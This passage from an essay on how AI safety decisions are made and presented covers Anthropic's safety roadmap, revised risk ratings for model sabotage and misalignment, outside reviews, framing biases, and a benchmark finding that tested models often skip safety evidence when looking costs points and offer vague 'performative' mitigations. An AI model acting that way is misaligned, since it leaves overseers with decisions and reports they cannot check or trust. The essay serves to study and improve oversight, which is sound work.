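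The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic signed. The UK government's summary of that pledge has no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead. Anthropic could argue that each signatory sets its own thresholds, but then the strongest promise in the Seoul pledges depends on documents that the companies can rewrite.

#### The published roadmap

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a list of dated safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. The policy describes the goals as public targets, not "hard commitments". The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap logs every change, and its *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording and dates. The table tracks four goals the company set in February 2026.

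| Goal | First target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, but Anthropic set no further goal |
| Launch ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Reported complete on 2 April; the first phase of one project then moved from 15 May to 30 September |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as the company's paid outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
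| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, with some tests less extensive than planned |

The jailbreak goal is the best example of a useful milestone, because Anthropic said beforehand how it would judge success. Anthropic compared an automated system with human testers on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human testing took weeks or months.

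Anthropic had a good reason to delay the security project. It wanted to put more people on basic security improvements, which it thought would reduce risk sooner. In October the company said it had broadly achieved the project's goals, but had not focused on the physical security that the original plan included. Readers can see this because the old text is still available, which is an improvement on the quiet revision of 2025.

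The roadmap has dates, milestones and a public record, but missing a goal does not stop a release. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to be enough. They may be enough when the leadership still supports the goal. They are less likely to work when the leadership decides that a goal demands too much, because the same people would then decide whether missing it was embarrassing. Williams and Freund say that the company is in effect judging its own performance, and suggest that it commit to minimum staffing or spending for its goals, which would be easy to keep and to check.

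### A schedule for the spending limit

The payment company can build most of these devices into the decision to release the prompt. It expects the limit to take 12 weeks, plus 2 more because the same engineers also have to build the prompt, so the limit is due in week 14. On the day it releases the prompt, the company makes one manager responsible for the limit, reserves the engineers until the limit works, and tells customers when it is due.

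| Week | What the company must have done | If it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Routed every payment through code that can block it | The owner tells the board, which adds engineers or stops other work |
| 9 | Blocked every oversized payment in a test written by another team | The agent accepts no new users |
| 11 | Switched the limit on for a random tenth of users | The agent accepts no new users |
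| 13 | Let outside testers try to get past the limit and report to the board | The launch waits until they have |
| 14 | Switched the limit on for everyone | The agent can pay only approved sellers |

The company should build the list of approved sellers before it releases the prompt, and program the list to take effect automatically in week 14. A manager who wants to delay the list then has to ask the board for an extension, and the company has to publish the new date beside the old one.

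The company also needs a trigger for imposing the list early, because something may go wrong before week 14. It expects to lose about 7 units a week with the prompt. It could impose the list the next day if losses reached 14 in any week, or if an attacker took over the agent even once. The fraud team should decide whether the trigger has been met, because the product team loses revenue when the list is imposed. Weekly losses normally vary, so the company should check past data to see how often they would reach 14 by chance.

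In the earlier model, if the limit arrived in week 18, the soft-first option would still break even. But the company should not treat week 18 as a second deadline, because the calculation assumed the limit was certain to arrive.

The fallback makes losing the limit much less harmful. With only the prompt, losing the limit would add 540 units of harm over two years. If the approved-seller list takes over in week 14 and holds weekly harm to 1.5 units, the loss would add 45. Counting harm alone, starting with the weaker control is then better than waiting unprotected as long as it raises the chance of losing the limit by less than about 53 percentage points, compared with 4.4 without the fallback.

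Users would still lose many useful purchases, and the company would lose revenue. If the feature's weekly benefit fell from 9 units to 3 and the company had been earning two-thirds of the difference, it would lose 4 units for each week the limit was late. The manager who counted next week's costs at half their value would then expect postponing the work to lose at least 3.5 units and gain 3, and so would finish the limit.

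## How the choice is presented to decision-makers

The people who choose between the four sequences usually rely on a product or safety team to work out and describe the options. How the team describes them can affect the decision as much as the facts do.

| Decision-maker | Typical decision | What they usually receive |
|---|---|---|
| Product head | Whether to ship a feature with a warning or wait for a limit | A short options memo |
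| Safety committee | Whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release | Test results, with a risk report or safety case |
| Board | Whether to accept a risk to the company or the public | A summary of those documents and the managers' recommendation |
| Regulator | Whether a company has met its legal duties | The company's safety framework, model reports and incident reports |
| Minister | Whether to accept a pledge or propose a law | An options memo from officials, often with estimated costs and benefits |

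An options memo compares several courses of action and usually recommends one. A risk report describes how much risk a system or company poses. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic chose the title "risk report" because it was not claiming to have reached a risk level set in advance.

Only the options memo has to compare alternatives, so a board could read a long risk report and learn how dangerous a model is without learning what would happen if the company waited three months.

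Large AI developers have formal processes for these decisions. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. Google DeepMind sends its response plans to internal councils when a model reaches an alert threshold. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports.

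Ziosi and colleagues point out that less is known about how companies decide to use a model internally, although staff often use the most advanced systems before anyone else. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and EU law, applies only in some cases to models used inside the company. A regulator who relies on such documents may therefore miss a risky decision that a company makes before release.

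### How published reports describe residual harm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is one of the most detailed public examples. Its summary rates four catastrophic risks in words. For instance, it rates the risk of an AI model sabotaging an organisation as "very low but not negligible", and the risk of new chemical or biological weapons as "low" with "substantial uncertainty".

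Readers can interpret words for probability very differently. A board member might take "very low" to mean one in a hundred when the author meant one in a million. In a 2014 study, Budescu and co-authors asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they took the wording of UN climate reports to mean. The answers were much closer to 50% than the official definitions, and printing the numerical range beside the words improved understanding.

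Numbers can also mislead. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI permits both words and numerical ranges, but Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to present either to help someone decide. A range with a sentence explaining what produces it would usually be more useful than a word or a score alone.

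The February summary is also vague about unfinished safeguards. On sabotage, Anthropic wrote that it hoped to improve its tests and protections "over time". The company's separate roadmap was more useful because decision-makers could plan around it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company set a date for its jailbreak-finding goal but stated only "moderate confidence" in reaching it, because research progress is hard to predict.

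Another Anthropic announcement, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, explains who loses from a restriction. It acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic sends requests about subjects such as virology to another model, Opus 5, while it sets up access for trusted researchers.

#### The rating that Anthropic corrected

In August, Anthropic changed its February rating for one risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that it did so because the filters that block help with biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, and the February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

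Anthropic used an AI model to search the contractors' messages. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from the company's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still changed its February rating from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

A rating can therefore be wrong because nobody thought to check part of the system. thezvi has proposed that risk reports include a section called "Risks Not Considered" that explains why the company left those risks out. The section would not have listed the contractor platforms, since nobody had thought of them. But it could have listed the systems Anthropic had checked, and a reader who knew about the platforms might then have noticed that they were missing.

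Anthropic also raised its risk rating for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic wrote that its own arguments probably still supported "very low", so the change reflected uncertainty more than a new estimate. According to The Next Web, senior staff had disagreed about it. A board needs to know about such a disagreement because a "low" rating can reflect either general agreement or a compromise between people who think the risk is negligible and people who think it is serious.

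The August report also used a different threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people who might build such weapons, while the new one covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic concluded that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but decision-makers should see the result under both definitions.

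#### What outside reviewers add

*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as "very low". A board that saw only the rating could not have known how weak the argument for it was, although a weak argument doesn't mean that the risk was high.

METR's review of the August section on misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more limited. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anyone who cites an outside review should state what the reviewers could see, because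 reviewers who rely on the company's report may miss whatever the company missed.

Still, these reports contain more than a company has to disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that he was sceptical of them at first but came to see the August edition as a moderately positive sign, assuming the company had not left out the worst.

### What a sound presentation contains

A safety case can help with part of the decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in other safety-critical industries, developers document everything they did about the risks they could not remove. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. But *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds that Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, does not explain how to assess the risk of accepting the remaining doubts. Engineers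 have to judge for themselves how a doubt might undermine the rest of the argument, how likely that is and what harm could result.

Ziosi and colleagues add that no safety case can rule out unknown risks, so relying on one may create a false sense of safety. It also concerns a single system in a specific setting, whereas someone choosing between a weak control now and a strong one later needs to compare sequences. A sound presentation of that choice contains:

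- all four sequences, with a reason for rejecting any that the author thinks unwise
- the residual harm in the gap under each one, with a range and a separate estimate for any permanent loss
- who bears the harm and who loses the benefits
- how long each option delays the stronger control
- the chance that the stronger control arrives late or never, judged by how similar projects went
- the findings that would change the recommendation
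- the person who accepts the remaining risk, and the date when that acceptance ends.

The last item matters because the people who choose a control often don't bear the harm it allows. A product head can accept a risk to the product's budget, but needs more justification to accept losses on behalf of users who don't know about them.

Even a complete memo can fail if the decision-maker doesn't understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes questions to test this, including which claims the decision-maker could remove from the safety case without changing the decision, what the downsides of declining or delaying would be, and what they might have misjudged if the decision proved unsafe after six months. Someone who cannot answer the question about delay has probably not considered withholding the system.

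### How presentation can distort the choice

#### Omitted options

In the 1990s Paul Nutt, a management researcher, studied 168 decisions in organisations and found that only 29% of the teams considered more than one alternative. In his work, decisions about whether to adopt a single proposal failed 52% of the time, compared with 32% when there were at least two alternatives. This correlation may not be causal, because urgent or difficult problems may both limit the options and cause more failures.

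Experiments show that people underestimate how likely the possibilities missing from a list are. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major causes, participants raised the share of failures they attributed to "all other problems" to only about 14%, when they should have raised it to about 47%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. Later experiments reproduced the effect, though part of it may come from unclear categories. These studies tested lists of causes, so they are indirect evidence about lists of options.

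#### The middle option

People often prefer an option more when it lies between two others. Simonson and Tversky reported in 1992 that when people chose between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one, half chose each. When a second group could also choose an expensive camera, 57% chose the mid-priced one and 22% the cheap one.

This "compromise effect" has appeared in many later experiments. Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha found support for it in a 2016 meta-analysis, but its size varied considerably. Most of the evidence comes from consumer products, and a safety committee that has to defend its reasoning may behave differently. Still, a memo that puts a confirmation prompt between doing nothing and switching the feature off makes the prompt look moderate. If the memo added a strict but partial limit, the prompt would no longer be the only compromise.

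#### Gain and loss wording

In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked participants to choose between programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the programmes in terms of lives saved, 72% of participants chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same programmes in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the certain outcome.

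The effect replicates well, but when the Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, the effect was about half as large as in the original. The effect also appears in experts. In a 1982 study by McNeil and co-authors, 84% of physicians preferred surgery to radiation for lung cancer when they saw survival rates, but only 50% did when they saw the matching death rates.

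The payment company can describe its prompt as preventing 30% of losses or as allowing the other 70%. Giving both figures makes the decision less likely to depend on the wording.

#### The label "interim"

Calling a control "interim" implies that something better is coming. No experiment appears to have tested whether the word makes people accept a weaker AI control, but similar labels have affected how people judge a drug. In a 2015 randomised experiment, Krishnamurti and co-authors gave about 600 people the same facts about a new drug. Calling it a "breakthrough" or "promising" roughly doubled the share who thought it was very or completely effective. This is only weak evidence about the word "interim", because it comes from one online experiment about drugs.

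The label "interim" also implies a forecast, and people are often too optimistic about when they will finish their own work. Buehler, Griffin and Ross found in 1994 that students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took 56. Researchers have since found similar optimism in many other tasks. A memo should therefore use "interim" only if it also gives the date of the replacement and the team's record of meeting such dates.

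#### Accepting the same defect again

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

Engineers had seen damage to these seals since 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how they analysed each new case, found reasons to think the joint would still hold, and presented the risk as acceptable for the next flight. Each acceptance then became evidence for the next. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". She argues that the managers mostly followed their organisation's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

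NASA was also preparing a stronger control. Engineers started work on a better joint in 1985, while the shuttle kept flying. That summer a manager imposed a formal constraint on launches because of the joint's seals, then waived it for every flight that followed, including *Challenger*'s last.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. They pointed to severe seal damage after a cold launch, but there had also been damage after a warm one, so the effect of temperature looked unclear. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the flights, including those without damage. Seals were damaged on only four of the 21 flights launched at 61°F or above, but on every flight launched below that temperature.

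Vaughan's study is a history of one organisation, so it cannot show how often such acceptance leads to disaster. After the shuttle *Columbia* was destroyed in 2003, investigators found that NASA had similarly come to accept damage from falling foam. Vaughan helped with that investigation, so it was not a fully independent test of her theory. Experiments that Dillon and Tinsley published in 2008 provide separate support. Participants judged managers who had escaped failure by luck almost as favourably as those who had clearly succeeded, and participants who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options.

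A decision-maker can resist this by looking at the whole history each time, because a request that describes only the next two weeks will nearly always look reasonable. If the payment company asks for a third extension on its spending limit, the memo should show all three requests and everything that has gone wrong since the first, including near misses.

### When AI models make the decision

AI models now help review safety decisions. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and asked whether a draft section of the August report was misleading. After a 24-minute review, the model judged the section candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as too reassuring and objected to the redaction of an important incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair.

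In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) used a benchmark called SAFE to test whether models look for safety evidence before they act. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each played a professional deciding whether to deploy an AI system, such as a hospital triage assistant or a fraud detector. The model could inspect safety evidence first or deploy immediately. If it inspected the evidence, it saw a finding and then had to halt, proceed, or proceed with a partial mitigation.

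A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150, and halting earned nothing. Tafveez varied the probability of finding a problem, its severity, the penalty for looking, and how the prompt described the evidence. This produced 900 scenarios, and Tafveez tested each model five times on each one.

When the prompt offered a named safety report, Opus inspected it 96.3% of the time, Sonnet 72.3%, GPT-5.5 68.4% and o3 48.3%. The severity of the possible problem had the largest effect. Inspection rates rose from 15% when it was negligible to 89% when it was severe for o3, and from 51% to 98% for Sonnet.

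The probability of a problem mattered much less. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by 13 percentage points for o3, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet, while Opus remained near 100%. If every undetected problem caused a failure, inspecting would be worth 15 points at a 10% chance and 105 points at 70%, so a model that weighed gains against losses should have responded strongly to the increase. This calculation is only a guide, because SAFE does not state how often a problem causes a failure.

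The models looked at evidence less often when they lost points for doing so. In a separate test of 50 scenarios, all four models always looked when looking lost them no points and did not oblige them to act. When looking lost them 60 points, the rate fell to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3.

Presentation also mattered in close cases. For each model, Tafveez took 25 decisions in which the model had skipped vague background records, and changed the prompt to describe a report that might exist. Depending on the model, 48% to 80% of the decisions switched to inspection, but only 20% to 68% of the explanations mentioned the change. He had chosen cases that were likely to be sensitive to such changes. Across the whole benchmark, the way the prompt described the evidence made no difference in 74% to 97% of matched scenarios.

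#### Vague mitigations

After inspecting, the models usually responded cautiously and halted when problems were serious. When they chose partial mitigation, they often gave no details. Another AI model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, judged the explanation "performative" in 94% of these cases for o3, 91% for GPT-5.5, 64% for Opus and 20% for Sonnet. In one example, o3 wrote that a mitigation could be introduced quickly but did not say what it was.

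These percentages measure how specific the explanations were, and a vague explanation doesn't prove that a mitigation would fail. The judge applied the label unless the model named a concrete step that someone could check, such as a threshold for withdrawing the system. But the prompt asked for only three to five sentences of reasoning, not a plan. Tafveez also considered partial mitigation the correct response to minor problems.

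The labels are also approximate. Two people classified 90 of the explanations given after inspection, across all three choices, and agreed on 82.2% of them. The AI judge agreed with one person on 81.1% but with the other on only 67.8%.

SAFE is also a simulation. The models exchanged points in a short test that openly offered them a chance to inspect, and no patient or customer could be harmed. They might behave differently in a real company, where evidence is scattered and nobody asks whether they want to see it. SAFE covers only four models from two companies. A developer that uses AI to prepare safety decisions can still apply one of its lessons by rejecting any mitigation that lacks a measurable step.

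### Two memos about the payment agent

In this example, the payment company's feature is already live, and the company has to choose a control for the weeks before the spending limit is ready. The memos use the assumed losses from the earlier model and add a fourth option, allowing payments only to approved sellers. The fraud team can impose this restriction tomorrow without delaying the spending limit.

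#### The misleading memo

**To:** Head of product

**Subject:** Interim protection for agent payments

The product team can release an interim confirmation prompt tomorrow. It will show the user the seller and the amount, and block each payment until the user approves it. In a published experiment, people who had to approve every action refused 66% of unrequested purchases.

The team expects the prompt to save users $36,000 over the next 12 weeks. It compared the prompt, which is the middle option, with leaving payments as they are and with switching off a feature worth $9,000 a week.

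Engineers plan to follow it with an enforced spending limit, which should prevent 90% of losses. The team recommends approving the prompt today.

#### The sound memo

**To:** Board risk committee

**Subject:** Protecting users until the spending limit is ready

Users lose about $10,000 a week to unwanted payments. The table shows the expected results of each option over the next 14 weeks.

| Option | Limit ready | Users' losses | Benefits lost | Total |
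|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt now, limit later | Week 14 | $98,000 | $0 | $98,000 |
| No new control until the limit | Week 12 | $122,000 | $0 | $122,000 |
| Payments off until the limit | Week 12 | $2,000 | $108,000 | $110,000 |
| Approved sellers only until the limit | Week 12 | $20,000 | $72,000 | $92,000 |

Losses with the prompt could range from $48,000 to $133,000, because people in different tests stopped between 5% and 66% of unwanted actions. The table does not include a rare attack that takes over many agents at once. The approved-seller list would limit where an attacker could send money, but the prompt might not stop the attack.

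The safety team recommends the list. The list's total is close to the prompt's, but the list reduces users' losses by $78,000, and the company would bear about two-thirds of the lost benefits. The prompt would have the lower total if it prevented more than about 34% of losses, if weekly losses were below about $9,200, or if the list delayed the limit by a week.

Three of the engineers' last ten similar projects finished at least a month late, so there may be a 30% chance that this one will too. Each week of delay with the list would cost another $6,500 in losses and missed benefits.

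The head of payments is responsible for delivering the limit. By approving this memo, the committee accepts the remaining risk until week 14. Payments then stop unless the committee has seen the losses so far and renewed its approval.

#### Why the first memo misleads

Every sentence in the first memo is true, but its 66% figure is the best result from any of the tests, and the company's estimate is 30%. The $36,000 saving also leaves out the $12,000 cost to users of delaying the limit by two weeks, which reduces the saving to $24,000. The memo omits the $98,000 that users should still expect to lose.

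The product head sees the prompt as a compromise because the memo leaves out the approved-seller list. Adding the list changes which option has the lowest total. The difference is small, so a reasonable committee might still choose the prompt, for example if it thought users would value the extra purchases more than the memo assumes. The committee would then know that keeping those purchases exposed users to larger losses.

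The first memo also calls the prompt "interim" without giving a date for the limit or the chance of a delay. Nobody has to accept the remaining losses, and no event would trigger a review of the decision.

A product team could write the first memo without meaning to deceive anyone, because people who have worked on a prompt naturally look for evidence that it works. A company is more likely to catch the omissions if it gives every team a template with a row for each sequence and requires a reason for any empty cell.
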